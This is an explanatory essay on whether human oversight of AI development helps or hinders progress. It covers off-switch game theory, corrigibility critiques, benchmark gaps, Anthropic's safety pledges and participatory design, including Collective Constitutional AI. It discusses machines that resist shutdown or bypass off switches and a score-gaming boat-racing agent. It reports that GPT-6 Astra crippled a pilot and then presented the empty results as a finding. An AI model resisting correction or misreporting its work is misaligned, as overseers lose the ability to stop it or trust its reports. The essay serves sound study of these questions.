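# Whether Human Oversight of AI Development Slows or Serves Progress

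## What oversight of AI development is, and what counts as progress

Human oversight of AI development is any step by which people can change, delay or stop what an AI developer builds or releases, including interviews with future users and acts of parliament. People who work on AI disagree about how oversight affects progress. Some see it as the way developers learn what people want and need, and conclude that a company that skips it will build the wrong thing. Others see mainly cost and delay, which hurt everyone who would have gained from an earlier release. Still others would like more oversight but doubt that it can last, because a company that spends months on checks may lose customers to one that does not.

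These views conflict less than they seem to, because the people who hold them often have different kinds of oversight in mind and mean different things by "progress".

### Who does the overseeing

Developers do much of the oversight themselves. In user research, staff watch people use a product or ask them what they are trying to get done. In preference training, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they chose. In a release review, staff test the finished model before launch and decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the result of one such decision. The two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while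 organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The people who will use a system, or live with its effects, can also take part through participatory design, which gives them a share in the decisions about it. User research does not guarantee them that share, since a company can interview nurses about a rota system and then ignore their answers. In participatory design, the nurses help decide what the system will do, and perhaps whether the hospital should have it.

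Outsiders also oversee AI development. Auditors examine a model or a company's records and report what they find, though they often depend on the company or the law for access. Regulators can set conditions before a product reaches the market. *Position Paper* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes the "regulatory sandboxes" of the European Union's AI Act, in which developers train and test systems under an authority's supervision. The authority can suspend or end the experiment if it sees serious violations of health, safety or rights. Courts usually act later. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights, partly because it lacked transparency.

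The timing matters because of a problem that Eguiluz and colleagues take from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Developers can easily change a technology while it is young, but nobody can yet foresee all the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. User research comes early and finds only what people can already notice or imagine, while courts deal with harm that has already happened and systems already in use.

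Oversight of AI development differs from the more familiar kind of human oversight, in which a person reviews a deployed system's individual decisions. For example, a caseworker might check a fraud alert before the office stops someone's benefit. The caseworker can protect that claimant from an error, but the system will make the same error again. Eguiluz and colleagues warn that reviewers without training, competence or authority may be worse than none, because their presence makes the system seem more legitimate than it is. If the developer changes the system because of the caseworker's corrections, those corrections also become oversight of development.

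### Capability progress and useful progress

Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do, as measured by tests. Useful progress is improvement in how well AI systems meet people's wants and needs. Wants are the things people ask for, choose or approve, and needs are the things that make their lives go better, whether or not they ask for them.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the model had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which leaves almost no room for improvement on that test.

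*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a different standard by testing whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. According to Scale, the company that built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a typical project takes a professional about eleven and a half hours and is worth about $200. Human evaluators judge the AI's work by a paying client's standards, comparing it with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good.

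When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its work fell short of the professional's on about five in six commissions.

The gap between 15.8% and 97.6% is easy to overinterpret, because the scores belong to different models and a percentage of mathematics problems is not on the same scale as a percentage of freelance jobs. A sixfold rise in less than a year also doesn't suggest that growing capability is useless to clients. The comparison does show that a score on one kind of test shouldn't be treated as a measure of the other.

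The index also shows why useful progress is harder to measure. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of basing it on the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A person who opens the 3D file sees this at once. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while the human figure was 6.25%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to compare them, but the researchers still needed people to establish how often a client would be satisfied.

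In a similar exercise, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models met 65% of the requirements, which the researchers count as failure because someone would still have to find and fix the rest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

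Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a further round in November. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores, met Epoch's standard for employees. Hong and colleagues had already suggested some reasons for such gaps between benchmark scores and performance at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often compare new models with old ones instead of with human workers, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

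The freelance index and Epoch's exercise both measure whether the client would accept the work. This captures only part of useful progress, because what a client wants may not benefit others. For example, a client can be delighted with an animated advertisement that does nothing for the people who watch it.

### Six things an AI system could serve

Value alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions, interests or values of the people it serves or affects. These are different targets, and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six of them in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). To see how they differ, suppose Tom tells the assistant on his phone to order the cheapest dinner it can find.

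An assistant that aligns with *instructions* does what Tom tells it to. It orders a single portion of plain rice, the cheapest item on any menu in town. Gabriel's examples of this failure are King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and a boat-racing game in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

An assistant that aligns with *expressed intentions* does what Tom means, so when he wants a proper meal at a modest price, it orders one. This takes a good deal of knowledge about language and custom, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on it. But an intention can be misinformed, irrational or harmful. A system that acts very fast, or in situations its user did not foresee, may also have no clear intention to follow.

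An assistant that follows *revealed preferences* looks at behaviour. Tom says he is saving money, but on most Fridays he buys fried chicken from the same shop, so the assistant gets him fried chicken. One problem is that many different preferences fit the same behaviour. Tom may love the chicken, or the shop may be the only one open when his shift ends. Gabriel's deeper objections are about the authority of such preferences. People choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences concern how other people should live. They also adapt to hardship, so a person who has never had much may stop wanting more, which makes their choices a poor guide to what they deserve.

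*Informed preferences* are what Tom would want if he were rational and had the facts. He has not noticed that delivery fees make the chicken more expensive than noodles from the shop around the corner. He would switch if he knew, so the assistant orders noodles. To do this, it has to correct the preferences it observes, and somebody must decide how to correct them. Even with all the facts, a person can still choose something bad for himself or for others.

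Tom has high blood pressure and would knowingly choose the salty noodles anyway. An assistant that aligns with his *interests* does what is objectively best for him, so it finds a meal with less salt. Gabriel argues that people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, since most accounts of it include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. But an assistant that overrules Tom about his own dinner takes away some of his autonomy. Gabriel's own objection to this approach is that a person's interest does not settle what is right; stealing, for example, might be in Tom's interest.

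Lastly, an assistant could align with *values* and do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Suppose the low-salt meal is cheap because the delivery firm keeps its riders' tips. The assistant would then order from somewhere else, or at least tell Tom. The riders matter for their own sake only under this aim. It is hard to decide whose values the assistant should follow. Rather than trying to find the one true moral theory and build it in, Gabriel argues for principles that combine several of these aims, and for a fair way of choosing them that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

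Tom's instructions, intentions and habits are evidence of what he wants, his interests are what he needs, and his informed preferences lie somewhere between. What oversight can find out depends on which of these it measures. Preference training collects approvals, so it reveals more about what Tom wants than about needs such as his health. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that existing alignment efforts rely heavily on preferences, and that researchers increasingly agree preferences are not enough. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. A developer who studies only Tom could miss what riders want or need.

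### Benefit to people and cost to the firm

The riders' lost tips are an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Neither Tom nor the company behind his assistant pays for the lost tips, so neither has much commercial reason to look for them.

Two more terms describe what a company can lose through oversight. The alignment tax is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. It is negative when the alignment work improves the product, and researchers have tried to measure it. First-mover advantage is the extra profit or stronger position a company gains by releasing before its rivals, which it can lose if a long review delays the release.

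Whether oversight benefits people is therefore a separate question from whether it costs the firm money, and all four combinations of answers occur. Cost here means net cost, after any extra sales the oversight brings in. Three of the examples below are invented but ordinary, and the restricted model example is based on Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

| | No cost to the firm | Cost to the firm |
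|---|---|---|
| **People benefit** | A maker of dictation software tests it on speakers with regional accents, fixes the errors they find, and wins new customers. | A developer limits access to a model that is good at breaking into computers, and gives up sales. The people it protects are mostly not its customers. |
| **People do not benefit** | A chatbot company adjusts its product to whatever keeps users clicking. They stay longer and are no better off. | A developer delays a launch to complete three versions of the same form, which nobody reads. |

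The claim that oversight serves progress is about benefit to people, while the claim that competition erodes oversight is about cost to firms. Both are true of the restricted model if the restriction prevents attacks, because it then makes AI better for people, but a rival can gain by selling the same abilities to everyone. Competition gives the dictation company no such reason to stop its accent tests, and may be why it started them. Nor does it discourage the chatbot company's oversight, which is cheap and profitable but benefits no one else. A company that avoids the unread forms loses nothing of value.

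Someone who counts only capability gains as progress will judge these cases differently. They will see the restricted model as finished work left unused, and the accent tests as a distraction from building a stronger system. Some arguments about whether oversight slows progress are about which kind of progress to count, and evidence about delays won't settle them.

People who do care about useful progress disagree about how much of the valuable oversight resembles the accent tests and how much resembles the restricted model. That proportion can change. If hospitals refuse to buy software that no auditor has examined, an audit that used to be a pure expense starts to help developers win contracts. Under a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds all competing developers, a developer that restricts a dangerous model still loses the sales, but no longer to a rival.

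## The case that oversight serves progress by finding out what people want

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay adapted from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls his field's usual way of building machines "simply bad engineering". Under this approach, which he calls the standard model, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine searches for the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Elsewhere, people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly, and nothing in the objective makes the machine protect what they forgot to mention.

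One of his examples is the social media feed. A company wants to show people posts they enjoy, but it can't measure enjoyment, so it tells the algorithm to maximise clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks by learning what people like, or by gradually changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell writes in a set of lecture slides, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He takes it as established that feeds have damaged democracies in this way, but his argument only requires that a stronger algorithm with the wrong target can score higher while serving its users worse. Discovering that clicks are the wrong target is therefore part of the engineering.

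Russell also answers people who treat talk of risk as opposition to AI by pointing out that nuclear safety engineers are not against electricity. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He concludes that a technology whose risks go unmanaged ends up delivering no benefits. But reactors had also become expensive to build, partly because of safety rules, so someone who fears overregulation could cite the same slowdown as evidence for their view.

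Russell proposes replacing the standard model with machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. A correction gives such a machine useful information, because a person who reaches for the off switch has probably seen something wrong with its plan.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out when a machine of this kind would accept correction. The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has a plan worth some amount *u* to the human, which is positive if the plan would make her better off and negative if it would make her worse off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know *u*, only a range of possible values and the probability of each.

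The robot moves first. It can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan at once, which is worth *u*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, which is worth *u*, or switch it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the human knows *u* and chooses sensibly. She allows the plan when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of *u* and 0, or max(*u*, 0). The average value of waiting, over everything the robot considers possible, is E[max(*u*, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait has to pick one action for all cases. Its best expected result is the larger of the plan's average value and 0, or max(E[*u*], 0).

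The first quantity is never below the second. In every case, max(*u*, 0) is at least *u* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*u*] and at least 0. If the plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

The philosopher Sven Neth criticizes the off-switch game, but his paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives a clear version of an example from Russell's book. Rob, a digital assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes entirely from avoiding bookings she would have regretted. If Rob is instead 90% sure that she wants the hotel,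 with values from −10 to 90, asking is worth only slightly more than booking outright (40.5 against 40).

Alice's answer is valuable because she knows something that Rob doesn't, so this argument for deference doesn't depend on humans having any special authority. If she pressed the switch at random, Rob would do at least as well by choosing alone. If Rob were already certain of *u*, it would have nothing to learn from her, and any chance of her making a mistake would be a reason to ignore her.

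The same inequality holds if a developer replaces the robot, a new design replaces the plan, and a test group or release reviewer controls the switch. But the proof assumes that the robot wants exactly what is good for the human, which fits a company less well because a company also wants revenue. A company whose feed is built to maximize clicks may learn from its users that the feed is making them miserable and still have no reason to change it.

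### What a check is worth

Suppose a company that cares about its users has designed a new homework tutor. The design has a 60% chance of helping pupils, worth +10, and a 40% chance of doing their thinking for them and leaving them worse off, worth −10. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect check would let a good design through and block a bad one, raising the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The check adds 4, so it is worth doing if the staff time and delay together take away less than 4.

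Real overseers make mistakes. If this one errs with probability *e*, a good design gets through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. The value is then 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*.

| Overseer's error rate | Value with the check | Most the check can cost and still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | Releasing at once is better |

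When a good design gains as much as a bad one loses, as here, oversight helps only if the overseer's error rate is lower than the share of the developer's designs that are bad. Oversight is therefore harder to justify for a developer with a good record. If 90% of its designs are good, releasing them at once gains 8 on average, and an overseer improves on that only if it errs less than 10% of the time. Oversight is easier to justify when bad designs do more harm. If each of the same developer's bad designs loses 50 instead of 10, oversight helps as long as the error rate is below about 36%.

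The two kinds of mistake also do different damage. In the original tutor example, an overseer who misses half of the bad designs but never blocks a good one raises the value from 2 to 4. An overseer who catches every bad design but blocks half of the good ones raises it only to 3. Apart from the cost of running it, a check that only misses bad designs can't leave users worse off than no check. A check that catches every bad design will leave them worse off if it blocks more than two-thirds of the good ones.

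Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume milder human error, with most mistakes made when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's uncertainty about *u* follows a bell curve. They find that the robot does better to wait when its uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the human's unreliability. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, call those assumptions typically unrealistic and extend the analysis to any pattern of robot belief and human error.

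In the case where Rob is 90% sure about the hotel, Neth calculates that an error rate of only about 1.2% in Alice's answers makes it better for Rob to book without asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or fooling herself about what she wants. The threshold is so low because even the worst possible booking would mean a loss of only 10 for Alice.

Neth distinguishes deferring to someone, which means doing what they decide, from listening to them, which leaves the decision with you. If Alice errs 2% of the time, listening still can't hurt Rob, which will book whatever she says. Likewise, apart from its cost, user research can't make a well-meaning developer's decisions worse on average, because the developer can ignore it. A regulator's veto can make them worse, because it binds even when the regulator is wrong. But the value of being free to ignore advice depends on the developer's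 judgement. Neth notes that if Rob starts with strange beliefs about Alice, its refusal to defer can look terrible from the outside.

### What the overseer has to know

The human in the game knows what she wants and what the plan will do. A developer's overseers often don't know one or both of these things.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that it would be irresponsible to offer an off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) addresses the general problem by comparing a robot that obeys every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. The second robot can do better when people make mistakes, because the first can never improve on its owner's decisions. Good product designers treat requests in much the same way. A teacher who asks for a bigger "submit"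 button may really be complaining that pupils can't tell whether their work has gone through.

The designer may guess wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot becomes less obedient than it should be when its model of the person leaves out something she cares about. Adding irrelevant factors makes the robot more obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are poor. Similarly, a developer who has never considered that teachers care about privacy will misread their complaints, and would do better for now to take the complaints literally.

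In the game, *u* includes what the human needs as well as what she wants. An overseer who measures only approval can miss what she needs, and models trained on approval can learn to flatter.

Knowledge of the system is a separate matter, and the developer usually has more of it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the game so that each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code was written for. Code that matches the system deletes the files, for a gain of 3 on the old system or 5 on the new one. New code on the old system crashes the computer, for a loss of 5, while old code on the new system merely fails, for a loss of 1.

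If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only if she has the new system, and the average result is worth 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code, where little can go wrong, without asking. Letting the human decide everything can therefore give a worse result, even if she is perfectly sensible.

Garber and colleagues also show that if either side knows everything the other knows, or can be told it, that side can safely make the whole decision. This favours giving reviewers full access to test results, not just a summary. When both sides play as well as they can, giving either side more information never lowers the expected value. But it can lead the assistant to defer less often, so how often the overseer makes the final decision is a poor measure of oversight.

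Sharing information doesn't help with harms that nobody has foreseen. In the tutor example, these harms count as misses, which make a check less valuable but not harmful. Collingridge's problem implies that such misses are likely to be common in early reviews.

The proof also assumes that asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, and again before it rinses a plate. The robot would never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be useless. When asking has a downside, the best policy is to ask only when the answer is really in doubt. For a developer, the downside includes whatever users lose while they wait, and it can be larger if a rival may release first.

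Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds and found a problem. If the robot proposes a bad action and the human tells it to shut down, the robot has a reason to stay on when it has other actions left to try, because one of them may be good. They solved this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the robot's work. A review that can only approve a product or cancel it gives developers a similar reason to resist. Letting the reviewer send the design back for changes removes much of the conflict.

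### When the machine is wrong about its own goal

The most damaging objection to the game concerns machines with design errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, supposes a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus where a minus should be in the machine's description of human preferences. The machine still learns from the human's instructions, but it interprets them using the faulty description. In half of the cases with this error, it does something that causes her a loss of 50, whatever she tells it. This happens in 5% of all cases, so her average loss across all cases is 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the machine isn't worth having.

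Carey argues that people most need an off switch when everything else has failed, including the part of the machine that is supposed to respect the switch. A simple override that shuts the machine down on command, regardless of its estimates, raises the human's expected result back to 0.9. The override fails if the machine can find a way around the switch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised a related objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", discussed in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022). A machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. This does no harm if it has learned correctly. If it hasn't, it may dismiss what you tell it, as in an example accompanying Freedman and Gleave's article, in which an assistant is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and,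 when you ask for chocolate, concludes that you are embarrassed to admit your plain tastes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is fallible, a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Neth adds that some machines might choose not to learn at all. The theorem assumes a machine that maximises average value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Neth accepts that such refusals might be rare, but thinks nobody has shown that they would be, and a single refusal could cause lasting harm if the action can't be undone.

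Defenders have several replies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an urgent request to stop is strong evidence of danger, so a machine with any concern for human preferences should become much more willing to shut down when it hears one. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Critics who expect a machine to carry on regardless have to assume that it badly misunderstands people or hardly cares about them, and Thorstad thinks they have yet to defend that assumption. This is a fair reply to the general worry, but it doesn't answer Carey, whose example is a machine that has misunderstood people in this way.

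Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a machine with a strict ranking of goals that puts deferring to humans and keeping the off switch working above the task. No amount of success at the task could then outweigh an instruction to stop.

Making machines easier to stop can also make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is more willing to wait but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a training method that leaves a system with no preference between running for a long or short time. In a simple game where the system collects coins and can press a button to play longer, it presses the button in only half its games, however many extra coins it could collect.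 The alignment tax is low when a machine asks because it has real doubts, but can be very high when its designers make it indifferent to carrying on.

Carey's objection counts against a particular way of building machines, but it supports the oversight of developers. A company that has misunderstood its users will interpret their complaints through the same misunderstanding, perhaps as the usual grumbling about change. More user research may not help, because the company already has the information and is misreading it. The company needs someone who can stop a release without first persuading the people who designed it.

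### Selling alignment

If systems that do what people want are better products, companies should be able to make money from them. There is some evidence for this. For example, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained on human judgments, to those of a much larger model without that training.

Anthropic has made a more ambitious version of the claim part of its strategy. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the founders' reasoning that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies are among the leaders, so it is better if they are. Those companies can then compete on safety and push their rivals to become safer, in a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that a company that leads the industry while acting safely exerts an enormous pull on the others. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* reports that Anthropic's chief technology officer,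 also a co-founder, calls starting such a race core to the company's mission.

Even that article accepts that customers can force some improvements. When a model is unreliable, they complain, and a chief executive may end up promising fixes. Once one company finds a fix, its competitors come under pressure to match it. Customers here play the human's role in the off-switch game, and this works because they notice the fault and can take their money elsewhere.

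The "race to the top" also has to spread precautions that cost sales, and the strongest evidence against it comes from Anthropic's own policy. In February 2026 the company narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes the new commitment to delay, which applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) presents the change as a conflict between high-minded intentions and the pressure to make money and beat competitors. A company can perhaps justify such a condition, since a delay achieves little if a less careful rival takes the lead. But the promise then lapses when rivals catch up, which is when they would most need an example to follow.

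Axios also reports that Anthropic did accept a loss in one case. It refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. So Anthropic will sometimes give up business on principle. But this customer wanted fewer restrictions, and Axios observes that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

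Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, objects to Anthropic's use of safety as a selling point. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says the company used a "veneer of safety" for marketing and has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its products can do now. The same article mentions that someone recently used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government. Anthropic's paying customers had little reason to notice the theft, and the people whose data was stolen could not put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.

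## The case for participatory design, and whether involving people improves systems

Participatory design gives people a say in how a system is designed, even if they aren't paying customers who can cancel a subscription. Trade unions were demanding such a say for their members long before chatbots existed.

### Metalworkers and newspaper staff

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own project on computers at work. *Designing Democracy*, a history of the movement, says the union worked with Olav Terje Bergo and Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had worked in defence research. They studied how the new systems planned and controlled factory work. According to *Creating Conditions Participation*, they broke with traditional research by working with employees, which gave the union's local clubs a new role. Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, traces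 participatory design to this period, when researchers and off-duty workers examined automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories.

Similar projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975–79) and Denmark (DUE, 1977–80). Norwegian law came to emphasise that workers should know about the systems used to plan their work and take part in designing them. According to the German design foundation Bauhaus Dessau, workers and researchers mainly learned from each other in these early projects. In UTOPIA (1981–85), they went further and designed a system together.

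UTOPIA's designers worked with graphics workers on tools for laying out pages and images. They built crude mock-ups and had the workers use them to act out their jobs, so that people could get a feel for equipment that didn't exist yet. *Bringing Design to Software* reports that the project produced a working system, TIPS, which several newspapers tested and an image-processing company eventually bought. The sale suggests that TIPS had some value, but nobody built a version without the workers' involvement for comparison.

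### Knowledge and rights

In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker and Ehn recall that UTOPIA, a project they both worked on, aimed to "give the end users a voice" and thereby improve the system. This combines two separate arguments, that users should have a voice and that giving them one improves the system.

One argument for participatory design is that it draws on workers' knowledge of their jobs. Someone who lays out newspaper pages knows what tends to go wrong just before the deadline, but may never have had to put it into words. A designer who has not done the job will not plan for these problems.

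The other argument for participatory design is that people have a right to a say in the things that shape their working lives, whether or not the product improves. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the researchers and unions shared a strong commitment to industrial democracy, the idea that workers should help run their workplaces.

The two arguments have different implications for developers. If users should be involved because of what they know, a company can consult the best-informed ones and then make its own decision. In Neth's terms, it listens without deferring. If people have a right to a say, they need some power over the result, and the company should consult everyone the system affects, including people who have no useful suggestions. A study that found no improvement in quality from participation would weaken the argument from knowledge. It would not refute the argument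 from rights, because a right to a say, like the right to vote, doesn't depend on producing better results.

Both arguments still appear in current guidance for AI developers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six organisations recommended involving outsiders to share out decision-making power, and 26 recommended it to understand the setting in which a system will operate.

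Developers seem to need to be told what other people think. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the public. The exact percentages don't mean much because the sample came largely from mailing lists and social media, and most practitioners also opposed the idea. Still, developers who relied on their colleagues' views to judge public opinion would be misled.

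### What happened when companies involved users

*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) is the best summary of the older evidence. It combined 82 studies of projects in which users took part in developing an information system. The benefits ranged from minimal to moderate. Participation improved attitudes and behaviour, such as acceptance of the new system, more than it improved productivity. Its effect on productivity was also smaller than that of participation in management generally.

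These results give the argument from knowledge only modest support. Better attitudes matter, since a system is useless if staff refuse to use it. But people may also like a system more because they helped make it, and He and King suspect that some of the effect on attitudes comes from academics and consultants promoting participation.

They advise deciding what the participation is for. A project should involve people personally if it needs them to accept the system, and make sure developers learn what users know about the work if it needs higher productivity. For example, letting nurses vote on the colour of a screen might help them accept the system, but it will not teach developers how a ward works at night.

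The benefit of participation is easier to see when participants have something that developers clearly lack. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reviews eight participatory AI projects, including one on machine translation for African languages that had little digital text. Speakers of the languages collected and annotated the data themselves, which made new datasets and benchmarks possible. Their participation added to capability progress as well as useful progress, because developers would have had much less data to train on without them.

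### A constitution by public vote

A language model has no single group of users who could sit around a mock-up. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried instead to involve the public by having people write the model's rules.

It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method that starts from a written list of principles, the constitution. The model first learns from answers it has revised to fit the principles, then from an AI's judgments of which answers fit them better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this has an advantage over ordinary preference training, because anyone can read a constitution and argue with it, while the values in preference training are buried in thousands of choices by paid raters.

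The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in a pilot. The rest used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements and asked everyone to vote on at least 30 before writing any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

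Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution can't bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements. To choose among them, the researchers used software that sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. A statement's score was the share of one group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the other:

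score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A simple majority isn't enough under this rule. If 95% of the larger group like a statement but only 40% of the smaller group do, it scores 0.38. The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off.

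*Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If a tenth of each group strongly objects to a proposal and everyone else agrees with it, the proposal scores 0.81 and becomes a rule.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to "choose the response that" has some quality. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds.

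About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public asked for more objectivity and more attention to accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Its rules also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often listed behaviour to avoid.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
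| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The differences in language, mathematics and helpfulness are too small to matter. The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model did this less on every dimension, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness only just statistically significant. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a summary for policymakers, simply calls the models equally harmless.

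The models also behaved differently in conversation. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. But on questions of political opinion, the public model matched Americans' views slightly less well, whatever their politics. It declined to give an opinion more often, probably because the public had asked it to be impartial, so people may want an assistant that doesn't repeat their own opinions.

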